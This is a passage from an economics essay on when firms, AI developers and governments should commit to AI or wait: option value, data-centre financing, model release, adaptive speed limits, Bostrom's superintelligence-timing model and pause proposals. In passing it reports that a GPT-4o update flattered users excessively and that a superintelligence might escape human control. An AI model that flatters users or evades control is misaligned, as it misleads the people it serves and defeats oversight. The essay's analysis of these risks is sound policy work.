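- **Rivals.** Tewari allows for competition only by subtracting a fixed cost of delay. If holding back cost the company $100,000 in lost customers, the share of progress that justifies deploying now would fall from 48 to 35 per cent. But rivals are making the same calculation, as in the races described earlier, and Tewari leaves that to later work.
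- **Financing.** The company can always pay for what it chooses. A company that might be unable to raise $2 million next year should value its pilot at much less, because it is buying a right that it may not be able to use.
- **The cost of flexibility.** A high ρ is free in the model. In practice, software that works with any supplier's model can be slower, more complicated and more expensive.
- **Later periods.** A company that deploys in the second period has only that period to recover the cost, which makes waiting look worse than it is. On the other hand, models will not stop improving after one year, and a company that waits for the next one will face the same choice again.

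In a version of the model with no time limit, the company deploys once AI models reach a quality threshold, as in the McDonald and Siegel example. With Tewari's figures, a system that fully captured progress in AI models would be worth installing when they reached about 41 per cent of the quality that a wholly rigid system would need. These figures are all illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI and business software. The formulas are useful mainly for showing which quantities a company should estimate.

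### Do companies wait?

There is some evidence that firms delay investment when they are unsure how AI will affect them. *Awaiting the prompt?* (Tewari, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a widely used AI assistant launched in late 2022. It attributes the fall to the option to wait, since managers did not yet know what the technology would do to their business. *The Option Value of Waiting* (Yue and Zhou, 2025) studied how investors value companies' AI investments under uncertainty. Tewari cites both papers as finding that uncertainty can hold back irreversible investment and make waiting more valuable.

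A fall in investment does not by itself show that managers were waiting for information. Firms with exposed workers might have cut investment because they expected AI to permanently reduce demand for their products, or because they were correcting over-expansion during the pandemic while interest rates were rising. One way to tell these explanations apart is to check whether investment recovers once managers know more. If they were waiting, it should recover, at least in the firms that get good news.

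The behaviour fits a wider pattern. American manufacturers that are less certain about the future invest less and hire more slowly, but they use more rented equipment and temporary workers, which they can later give up.

Spending on research and development (R&D) follows the business cycle less closely than private spending on equipment and buildings. Using American data going back to 1950, Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, find a correlation with output over the cycle of 0.45 for R&D and 0.73 for equipment and buildings. R&D even rose relative to output in the recessions of 1982, 1990, 2008 and 2020, when uncertainty was high.

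Crouzet and Eberly's explanation extends Pindyck's point that a firm may learn the cost of a research programme only by starting it, whereas a company considering a new plant can watch wages and material prices without building anything. They use an earlier Pindyck model in which a firm pays for a project in stages and can stop at any time. The finished project is worth V, and the firm's estimate of the remaining cost changes unpredictably, with volatility σ.

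If a firm's estimate of a project's cost changes only when it spends money on the project, and the interest rate is zero, the firm should go ahead when the expected cost is below V(1 + σ²/2), where V is the value of the finished project and σ measures uncertainty about its cost. With V at 100 and σ at 40 per cent, the limit is 108. The firm should therefore begin a project that it expects to cost just under 108 and return 100, because it can stop if the costs turn out high and finish if they turn out low. If the estimate changes whether or not the firm spends, as it does when wages or material prices move, more uncertainty lowers the limit.

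Crouzet and Eberly show that uncertainty could explain the pattern, but they do not measure how much of it uncertainty explains. An older explanation is that firms change their R&D budgets slowly because changing them is costly.

Adopting AI involves both sorts of uncertainty. An insurer can learn how good next year's models are and what they cost by waiting, but it has to try a system to learn whether its claims staff trust it or how often a model misreads the insurer's records. So it makes sense to delay spending whose value depends mainly on the next model, and to start spending that helps the insurer learn about its own staff and records. This is a stronger reason to run a pilot than the one Tewari gives, where the pilot builds ability by a known amount and provides no new information.

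### What the builders are committing

Companies that build data centres for AI have less room to experiment. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $41 billion. He expects American projects to require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, a larger share than any earlier American infrastructure boom took. The total includes planned projects that may never go ahead, and a March draft put the cost at about $8.2 trillion for a slightly different set of projects.

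Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet do much of this spending. Their capital expenditure rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections of over $800 billion for 2026, which for the first time would be more than the cash their businesses generate.

How much of this is irreversible depends on what the owner could do with each part if demand disappointed. Scaling up Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for a smaller campus gives these costs for one gigawatt:

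| Part | Cost | If demand disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $28 billion | The owner can move or sell them, but they lose value quickly as better chips arrive |
| Building and cooling | $11 billion | Another computing company could rent it, but it may need an expensive refit for newer chips |
| Power connection and related works | $2 billion | Nobody can move it, but it stays valuable while new connections take years to get |

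As with the steel mill, resale gives little protection in a general slump. Lenders have begun to accept AI chips as collateral, as they do aircraft, but Van Nieuwerburgh warns that chips have a shorter economic life and a less certain resale value.

Being early is also expensive because the chips have a short life. Suppose chips last four years, the building and power connection last twenty, and capital costs 6.6 per cent a year. A finished one-gigawatt campus that stands idle for a year then costs its owner about $10 billion, almost $9 billion of it for the chips. A building with power but no chips costs about $1.5 billion a year to keep empty.

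This suggests that a company can start the site, power connection and building early, since they take longest and cost about a third of the total, and order chips only when customers appear. The early spending would buy the right to continue, as the first payment on the widget factory does. The plan works less well if chips are scarce, because a company may have to reserve them years ahead, or if the next generation of chips needs a different building. Older computing racks used 5 to 10 kilowatts each, while current AI racks can use more than 100.

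### Who holds the part that nobody can undo

Technology companies are also passing some of the commitment to others. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a shift towards leases, joint ventures and separate companies that borrow against a single site. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, also reports in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) a shift from cash to debt. It considers the risks to financial stability moderate, but says the boom can last only if AI companies meet high earnings expectations.

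Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Hyperion, a campus of about two gigawatts that Meta is developing. Meta sold 80 per cent of the project to Blue Owl, an investment firm, for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion against a project worth about $30 billion. At the costs Van Nieuwerburgh gives, that sum would cover the buildings and power for two gigawatts, but few of the chips.

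Meta is the only tenant. It has signed five four-year leases, running from 2029 to 2049, and can leave all or part of the site when any of them ends. Companies also replace the chips about every four years, according to a presentation from Columbia Business School. If Meta leaves, the owners sell the site, and Meta must pay the difference if it sells for less than a value fixed in the contract.

That guarantee makes the right to leave worth less than it looks, because leaving costs Meta more when the whole industry has made a mistake than when only Meta has. Suppose the guaranteed value at a renewal date is $20 billion. If Meta has fallen behind but other companies still want computing, the site might sell for $18 billion, and leaving would cost Meta $2 billion. If demand has collapsed everywhere, the site might sell for $6 billion, and leaving would cost $14 billion.

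The arrangement also costs more than ordinary borrowing. The debt pays 6.58 per cent, which Van Nieuwerburgh thinks is at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid by borrowing directly. That adds up to over $5 billion in extra interest over the life of the debt. He thinks the main benefit to Meta is keeping the debt off its balance sheet, which protects its credit rating and share price, so the $5 billion is a poor measure of what Meta would pay for flexibility.

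If the campus turns out to be a mistake, Meta loses first, because it bears the risk of cost overruns and delays during construction and has promised either rent or the guaranteed value afterwards. If Meta could not pay, Blue Owl would lose its stake next, because with debt at 90 per cent of the project's value, a 10 per cent fall wipes out the owners. The lenders would lose after that. Their protection depends on Meta's financial health, which a collapse in AI would also damage.

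These promises are hard to see from outside. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the large cloud companies have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets. Meta is certain to owe either future rent or its guarantee, but neither is on its balance sheet yet. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that about $1.4 trillion of debt is in structures of this general kind and that banks hold roughly half of it, according to Xu Chao's account of a Brookings podcast, published on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Selling a commitment doesn't make it reversible, because the country will have the same buildings to use or abandon. But some of the loss would fall on banks and bondholders who had no say in whether to build.

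Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also pass commitments on to other firms. They have no public credit rating, so they generally get computing through agreements with cloud companies, relying on those companies' stronger balance sheets. The cloud company could then lose money if the developer gets fewer customers than expected.

### How the builders explain themselves

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, try to infer from investment figures what companies must believe about AI. In interviews, two chief executives have also given opposing reasons for their spending decisions.

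Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought the risk of spending too little was greater. He argued that if superintelligence became possible in three years, a company that had planned for five would be poorly prepared for what he considers the most important new technology in history. He added that developers who depend on investors' money face a different risk from Meta's.

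In a February 2026 interview, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the risk of buying too much computing. A developer has to order computing a year or more before it needs it. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but a developer that bought enough computing for another such year could go bankrupt if the growth came a year late. Amodei expects extremely capable AI within a few years, but he is less sure how quickly customers will adopt it and pay for it, so he could not decide how much computing to buy from his forecast of the technology alone.

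A simple example shows how both could be right. Suppose a company orders computing a year ahead, and each dollar of it can serve two dollars of sales. Customers will want to spend $100 billion if growth comes on time and $20 billion if it comes a year late. The company's profits, in billions of dollars, are:

| Order | Growth on time | Growth a year late | Average if the chance of "on time" is 70% |
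|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | −30 | 26 |
| 35 | 35 | −15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The largest order has the highest average payoff, but a developer that could not survive a loss of more than $15 billion would go bankrupt 30 per cent of the time if it placed that order. If it values staying in business at more than $20 billion, it should order 35 instead. Meta's advertising profits would let it survive a $30 billion loss, so it should place the larger order.

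If growth has a 30 per cent chance of coming on time, the largest order loses $6 billion on average, while the smallest still gains $10 billion. Meta should then place the largest order only if missing the boom would cost it more than about $53 billion beyond that year's missed profits. Zuckerberg's argument depends on this kind of further cost, the loss of a position in the industry that Meta could not buy back later.

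Under the option rule, as in the widget factory example, the decision depends on the loss in the bad case, not on a bigger gain that would still be there after waiting. Amodei's reasoning follows this rule, but Zuckerberg's conflicts with it unless a company that is late can never catch up. Leads in AI have been short so far, so a company that relies on Zuckerberg's argument should say how likely it thinks a permanent lead is.

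Both men also simplify the choice by discussing only how much to spend, when a company can also choose the order of its spending. It can build first and buy chips later, or sell spare computing to other companies if its own products disappoint. As in the models of investment lags, a long construction time makes starting early more attractive, as long as the company can stop. Meta seems to have taken this approach. Within weeks of Zuckerberg's remarks, it closed a deal that gives it the option to leave Hyperion every four years.

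### Releasing a model

A developer that has trained a model must still decide whether to release it, and some forms of release are easier to reverse than others. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can later restrict, change or withdraw it. But once the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week the weights were circulating on the open internet.

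A firm can withdraw a hosted model, but not always easily. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users excessively. That August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users objected that it quickly restored the old model for paying customers. Withdrawal also cannot undo any harm people have already done with the model, or take back any answers rivals have already collected for distillation.

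For an AI developer, releasing a model in stages serves as a pilot. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, and looked for signs of misuse along the way. OpenAI could not undo a release, but each one gave it evidence to use in deciding on the next.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights immediately has the same payoffs as the earlier commitment, with a 70% chance of gaining 250 and a 30% chance of losing 250, for an expected value of 100. The developer could instead host the model for a year, learn for certain whether it does more harm than good, and then publish the weights or withdraw the model. If it does more good, the delay reduces the gain from 250 to 230. If it does more harm, withdrawing it undoes a share *s* of the harm. The expected value of hosting first is then 0.7 × 230 − 0.3 × 250(1 − *s*), or 86 + 75*s*.

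Hosting is better than publishing at once if withdrawal would undo more than about 19 per cent of the harm. The developer could instead keep the model private for a year and run tests that are right 80 per cent of the time, an option that came to 119 earlier. Hosting is better than waiting and testing if withdrawal would undo more than 44 per cent of the harm.

The share of the damage that withdrawal stops depends on the kind of harm. Withdrawing a model that flatters people or gives poor advice stops most of the damage, and releasing it to the public may be the best way to learn. Withdrawal undoes almost nothing once someone has used a model to make a biological weapon. Hosting first is then worth about 86, less than the private tests, so the developer should test before letting anyone outside use the model. Many models carry both kinds of risk, so a developer can release a version with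 the most dangerous abilities blocked and keep the full version for a few trusted users. That protects the public only as long as the blocks hold and nobody steals the weights.

A developer's freedom to withdraw a model also burdens the companies that use it. An insurer whose claims system is built around one hosted model must retest everything when the supplier changes or retires it. If the insurer holds the weights and runs the model itself, nobody can take that version away, but it must maintain the model and gets no improvements unless it installs them. In Tewari's terms, the insurer should ask how much of the supplier's progress its system can use, and also whether the system would still work if the supplier changed or withdrew the model.

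## Governments: regulating, building capacity or pausing

Like developers, governments deciding how fast AI should spread rely on evidence from testing models in private and from releasing them. The economists who have modelled this decision give opposite advice, largely because they disagree about which source provides more information.

### Whether evidence comes from time or from use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns how dangerous a technology is simply as time passes. Slow adoption then gives up some benefits but doesn't delay this learning, so they find that adoption should begin slowly and speed up later. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it even more slowly.

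Joshua Gans replied, in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, that people may discover harms mainly by using a technology, in which case slow adoption also delays the discovery. Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can later give the technology up. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles also assume that evidence comes from trying a system out. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) they conclude that combining compulsory testing with liability for harm to other people comes close to the best outcome if tests are cheap, but that testing alone is not enough.

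Suppose a new technology has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. Each unit in use brings a benefit of 10 a year if it is safe and does 15 of damage a year if it is not. The government can allow up to 10 units over two years, and nobody can withdraw a unit once it is in use. Any evidence arrives at the end of the first year and settles the question. The expected totals are:

| Units allowed in the first year | If evidence comes with time | If evidence comes only from use |
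|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| None | 70 | 25 |
| 1 | 68 | 68 |

A one-year ban is the best policy in the middle column but the worst in the last. Allowing a single unit is almost as good as the ban in the middle column and by far the best policy in the last, so a government that doesn't know where its evidence will come from should allow a little use. Reversibility matters as much as Gans argues. If the government could withdraw units after bad news, allowing all 10 at once would be worth 95, because a mistake would last only a year.

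### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow both kinds of learning at once, including evidence that needs both, such as a side effect that appears only after people have used a technology widely and for long enough. In their model, a firm chooses at each date how far to scale the technology up and can never scale it down. The firm may know more than the government, and it is more eager to go ahead than is best for society because it bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain.

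One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that rises when the evidence supports it. The government works out how far it would scale the technology itself at each date, given only its own information, and forbids the firm to go further. In one example, the cap is 1 unit in the first year, and in the second year it rises to 10 if the news is good and stays at 1 if it is bad.

Suppose the firm keeps all the benefit but bears only 5 of the 15 in damage. Without a cap, it would start with 10 units, because it expects 110 from doing so and only 74 from starting with 1. Society would get 50. The cap limits the firm to 1 unit at the start, and society gets 68. Suppose instead that the firm has secretly discovered that the technology is harmful. It would lose money on even one unit, so it starts with none, though the cap would allow one, and society avoids a loss of 30 that the government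 could not have foreseen.

The general result follows the same logic. If a firm is more eager than society to use the technology but still holds back, it must have a reason that society would share. So whatever the firm knows, and however little it cares about the harm, society does at least as well as it would if the government ran the technology itself. No other set of taxes and rules can guarantee a better outcome, because the firm might know nothing that the government doesn't, in which case the government cannot improve on its own best plan.

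The cap also needs no binding promise, unlike the refusal to build flood defences in Kydland and Prescott's example. At each date the government would choose that cap anyway, so it has no temptation to change it and firms gain nothing by betting that it will. A fixed two-year ban would need a binding promise, since a government that got good news after a year would want to lift it. So would a charge on firms that falls as they approach the limit. It would push a firm to continue when it had private reasons to stop, and the government would later want to flatten it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if there are only finitely many possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that provides the guarantee without a binding promise.

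A cap cannot make a firm go faster, so the result is of little use when a firm is too cautious and might shelve something useful that earns it little. The result also covers only one firm under one government. If a rival abroad has no cap, a cap at home may only change who goes first. The government must also be able to measure scale, and for AI it is unclear whether that means users, computing power or the tasks a model can do.

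Waiting can also give researchers time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a harmful technology may become safe over time. This can happen more slowly at larger scales because the harm is harder to repair, which would give the government a second reason to start with a low cap.

### When to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is known for warning about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that people alive today may have good reason to accept a large risk from it. He compares them to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation.

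The average person alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, if it went well, would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. Launching it now instead of never therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *p* is the chance of disaster, which is true for any *p* below 97 per cent. If a good outcome added only 20 years of life, *p* would have to be below 33 per cent.

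A government could also wait while researchers reduce the risk. Let *r* be the rate at which safety work reduces *p*, m₀ the death rate today (1/40 a year) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Waiting raises the chance of success at the rate *rp*. It also means that people die before the launch at the rate m₀, which wastes a success chance of m₀(1 − *p*), partly offset by the ordinary life they enjoy in the meantime, which comes to m₁. The best time to launch is when the two sides balance:

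*rp* + m₁ = m₀(1 − *p*), which gives *p** = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + *r*).

If the initial risk, p₀, is above *p**, the best delay is ln(p₀/*p**)/*r* years. Otherwise, the government should launch at once. Since m₁ is tiny, the rule is roughly to launch when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success is no higher than the death rate. Bostrom credits this rule to a 2021 model that weighed the risk of launching against the risk of extinction from other causes.

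| Share of the remaining risk that a year's work removes | Launch once the risk is down to | Delay if it starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

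(The paper's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* spotted the slip.)

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is slow, people die during the wait and the launch becomes only slightly safer. If progress is fast, a short wait removes most of the danger. When the risk starts at 50 per cent, the longest optimal delay under the formula is about 9.6 years, which occurs when a year's work removes 7 or 8 per cent of the remaining risk. If a year's work removes less than 2.3 per cent, launching at once is optimal under the formula, even with equal chances of extinction and very long life.

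The 97 per cent figure assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch, if safety never improves, falls to 44 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, this limit would rise to 72 per cent. Bostrom also tries versions in which people value extra years less as they gain more of them. These make the planner more cautious but do not change the pattern much.

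In a more detailed version, safety work speeds up once a system capable of general intelligence exists, because researchers can study the system itself. Bostrom assumes that they then remove risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for the following year, and more slowly after that. The first two periods together would cut the risk almost in half. The best pause often ends when one of these periods does, after 3.6 months or 1.3 years. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move fast until the system exists and then pause briefly before using it widely.

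### Whether that delay teaches anything

In most of these versions, waiting makes the system safer but gives nobody new information. The planner knows from the start how fast the risk will fall, so she could set the launch date immediately. In Mensink and Requate's terms, the delay has postponement value but no information value.

Bostrom's planner can learn about the risk only in the version of his model that includes tests. In that version she doesn't know the risk, which may be anything from 1 to 99 per cent when the system first exists. She runs a test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. She launches early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, rather than setting a date in advance.

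The tests can delay the average launch or bring it forward. In one scenario they delay it from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cut the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another they bring it forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. The planner is better off in all eight scenarios, but by at most 3.6 per cent.

The gains are small partly because the tests are weak. If risks stayed constant, a system with a 10 per cent risk would pass three tests in a row 73 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk would do so 51 per cent of the time, so three passes would barely distinguish them. A system with an 80 per cent risk would almost never pass three. Better tests would be worth more, provided those in charge were willing to act on a failure.

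### Whose lives the calculation counts

Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive and leaves future generations to later work. That choice largely determines the answer, because it sets how much is lost by waiting. For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, an old person's death during the wait doesn't count as a loss, and the relevant rate is the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction. The table applies the same formula to three views of that loss, assuming a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety work that removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year.

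| What waiting costs | Yearly rate | Launch once the risk is down to | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people alive today | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| The same deaths, if other medical advances cut the death rate by 90% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 24 years |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

Even in the first row, the government would lose little by waiting longer. Launching at once gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and the best delay adds less than a year. A ten-year delay reduces life expectancy to 1,023 years but cuts the risk of extinction to 7 per cent. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated that people willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for future generations would wait about 11 years. The case for launching at once therefore depends on giving future people almost no weight.

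In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that people care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live, and that many care about future generations. He also says the paper doesn't discuss consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. In the forum discussion, Jan Kulveit similarly said that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, said that earlier generations would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality if they had followed the same reasoning.

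Bostrom replied in that discussion that he was working out what one moral view implies, without claiming that the view is the whole truth. He added that governments already spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. Habryka answered that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

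Other readers objected that average life expectancy doesn't show who gains. If only 3,000 billionaires got 1,400 years, the average would stay almost exactly at 40. They also argued that a few people in control of a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which would be worse than extinction. Both objections lower the value of launching. Bostrom warns that his analysis does not imply support for any particular policy.

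### Building the power to act without using it

Governments do not have to choose a launch date now. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that they avoid heavy regulation for the time being and spend generously on the ability to regulate well later. They write for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and their case rests on four assumptions:

1. AI might cause a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
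2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what they will risk, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

The second assumption is the reason not to write detailed rules yet, and the fourth is the reason to do something now. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law regulating home audio taping, which became mostly obsolete almost at once, when people began copying music on personal computers. They also describe a 2024 California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later DeepSeek released R1, and the final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

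Their main measures, with the costs they concede, are:

| Measure | What it makes possible later | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to a government agency | Officials hear of a danger early and learn to handle sensitive data | Small: an abandoned federal rule would have asked about five companies for an email every few months |
| Published safety policies | Researchers and rivals can check what companies promise | Possible loss of trade secrets |
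| Independent audits | Officials can rely on what companies tell them | More than for reports, but still modest |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | Warnings arrive even when no one has broken a law | Some frivolous lawsuits |
| Definitions that an agency can update | A law still covers the right models in five years | Less control by elected politicians |
| Hiring experts and funding public testing | Governments can act in months | Public money |
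| Better security at AI companies | A government can still control a model, because nobody has stolen it | Effort to meet new standards |

Governments can also keep options open by not blocking other governments' rules too early. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it probably would not have reversed such a mistake. Congress can still override state laws later, once it knows which ones cause problems.

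The word "radical" refers to the scale of spending. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, since even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless would be worth its cost if it might improve the most important transition in history. But as Sarma and colleagues warned, a large enough possible catastrophe can justify any spending, so this argument cannot help a minister choose between two programmes. Political influence is also limited, and a government that uses it up on one bill has less for the next. The cost of capacity building still matters, since the earlier comparison of three acts showed that an expensive programme can be worse than doing nothing.

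Free-market critics object to giving regulators this power at all. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, describes their fear that regulators will imagine problems that justify using it. He admits that he cannot rule out abuse, but argues that companies would rather face a competent regulator than a panicking one. The essay leaves out wider emergency powers because a government could use them against companies it dislikes. Some of its measures, such as testing models, have little potential for abuse, but more capable agencies are also more useful to anyone who captures them.

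One reader of Bullock's article pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026 that lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that has done most to regulate technology in the United States. Such an agency may lose expertise whenever the government changes. The government also dropped the federal reporting rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. If regulatory capacity depends on one administration, the option it provides may be lost within four years.

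A different objection is that governments should wait and build nothing new. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes Adam Thierer's view that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete near-term threat, with targeted laws for particular abuses. Rinehart's *The Value of Waiting* (2025) uses option theory to defend this view, arguing that a government that changes the rules for every innovation risks getting them wrong and should often wait to see where problems arise. This is a good argument against detailed rules but a weak one against reporting duties, because without them officials may see the problems only after the harm, or never.

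People who fear a catastrophe object that if dangerous systems arrive within three years, a well-informed agency that has not yet used its powers may be too late. Winter and Bullock reply that strict rules in democracies might not reduce the risk, since research would continue elsewhere, and that a wealthier society with better AI might be better at preventing other disasters. They add that people who support stricter measures should still back Winter and Bullock's proposals, because these have a realistic chance of becoming law. *Radical Optionality* (2026), LawAI's announcement of the essay, concedes that some safety measures hold back innovation.

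Another reader of Bullock's article noticed that it leaves the hardest part unresolved, deciding when to use the option. The article mentions rules that take effect when a trigger occurs, but it proposes no trigger. The history of Anthropic's policy suggests why a trigger matters. A government that has hired experts and gathered reports can still argue over every warning until it is too late to act. It would be more likely to act if parliament had decided in advance who must respond to a report, and by what date.

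### A pause as a way to keep options open

Supporters of a moratorium also argue that it keeps options open, because a government can lift a ban but nobody can undo the release of a superintelligence that escapes human control. Toby Ord made the underlying argument in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity cannot learn by trial and error from a catastrophe it does not survive, so it should first reach safety and then take its time over irreversible choices.

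The most detailed proposal comes from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, fewer than the largest models of 2023 used, and allow runs above 10²² only under supervision. Countries would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored buildings and stop research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using today's AI.

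A pause keeps open the option of launching later, but not for the people who die before then, about 170,000 a day by Bostrom's count. Its value also depends on what researchers learn during it. Bostrom argues that a pause is most useful once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it. The treaty would stop development well before that point, which is safer, but researchers would learn less about the systems people fear. An early pause is therefore justified only if it leads to enough progress in theory, experiments on existing models and better institutions.

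Each country must also be able to check that the others are complying. Inspectors and satellites can find large training runs, which need buildings with the power supply of a town, but research on better training methods could continue in secret because it needs only people and a few computers. If that research made training ten times more efficient, a run of 10²³ operations would achieve what 10²⁴ does now, so countries would have to keep lowering the limit. The institute's team concedes that advances in AI could weaken the agreement, and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

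Bostrom lists other ways a pause might backfire. Work could move to less careful countries or into military programmes exempt from the ban. A pause that came too early and seemed pointless could make people less willing to accept one later. Secret cheating, or accusations of it, could cause conflict. In the races described earlier, each side kept holding back only while it believed the other was doing the same. Weak verification might therefore leave the careful countries behind without slowing the rest.

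A pause could also end in a sudden jump in scale. Suppose companies stop training larger models for three years while chips and methods keep improving, so that each year the same money buys ten times as much effective computing. When the ban ends, they could scale up a thousandfold at once, and nobody would have experience of the models in between. Banning research and limiting chips would make the jump smaller, but governments would have to supervise scientists as well as machines. Governments could also prevent the jump by raising the permitted scale in steps, which would turn the pause into an adaptive speed limit starting at the current scale.

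The opposite danger is that the ban never ends. Bostrom fears this could happen even to a short moratorium, because officials may find a reason for delay each time it is due to end, or because the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting. In his model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and a year's work removes 10 per cent of what remains, launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years and waiting 9.4 years gives 910. If a permanent ban would leave people with 40 years, a rough estimate is that the pause is still worthwhile unless its chance of becoming permanent exceeds 24 per cent.

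That limit is generous because the starting risk is high. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a permanent ban would outweigh the benefit of the eight-month pause. The calculation again counts only people alive today. For someone who cares about later generations, a permanent ban is much less bad than extinction, because people would survive and could repeal it.

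An expiry date would make a pause less likely to become a permanent ban, but developers could prepare for that date, and restraint tends to break down when everyone knows when it will end. Ending the pause once researchers pass agreed safety tests would avoid a fixed date, but Bostrom thinks sensible criteria would be hard to specify precisely.

He considers a pause by the leading developer the least risky kind, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But it can last only as long as the developer's lead, which is currently a few months. A national moratorium can last longer but carries more risk of military exemptions and bureaucracy. An international moratorium could last longest, but he thinks it is also the most likely to become permanent.

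### Where current laws stand

The laws now in force are much closer to capacity building than to a pause. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It protects staff who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Neither law limits what a company may train or release. Winter and Bullock regard them as a second-best substitute for a federal law.

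The European Union goes further. Under the code of practice for its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models write a safety framework and a report on each model, and some of these documents go to a regulator, the European AI Office. The Act also lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, so the Commission can already stop a release. Officials have the reports they would need to decide when to use this power, though most of the leading developers are in the United States.

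The Act's rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring are closer to a full commitment, because they specify in advance what companies must do. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. The delay is weak evidence against the view that regulation is hard to undo, because legislators changed course before the duties began. But companies that had prepared for the original dates had already spent money that others saved by waiting for the rules to settle.

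## Testing arguments that there is no time to wait

The EU's rules on AI in hiring came with a written deadline, which legislators later moved. People who say that AI leaves no time to wait can rarely point to a written deadline, so listeners must judge whether a deadline exists at all.

A sound argument for committing now has to show four things:

1. The chance will lapse, at a rate that someone has estimated.
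2. Waiting would teach too little to make up for the risk of losing it.
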